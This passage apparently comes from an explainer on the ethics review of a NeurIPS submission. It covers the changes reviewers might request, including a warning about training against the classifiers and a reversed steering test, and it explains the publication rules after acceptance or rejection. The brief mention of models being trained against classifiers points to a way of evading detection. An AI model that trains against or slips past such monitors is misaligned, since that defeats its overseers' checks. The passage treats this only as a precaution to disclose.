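These gaps would justify asking the authors to name the licence, warn about training against the classifiers and, preferably, add the reversed steering test. They would not justify rejecting the paper, because the NeurIPS rules reserve rejection on ethical grounds for extreme cases. If the conference accepted the paper, its ordinary reviews become public. If the conference rejected it, the authors had two weeks to decide whether to make the submission public.
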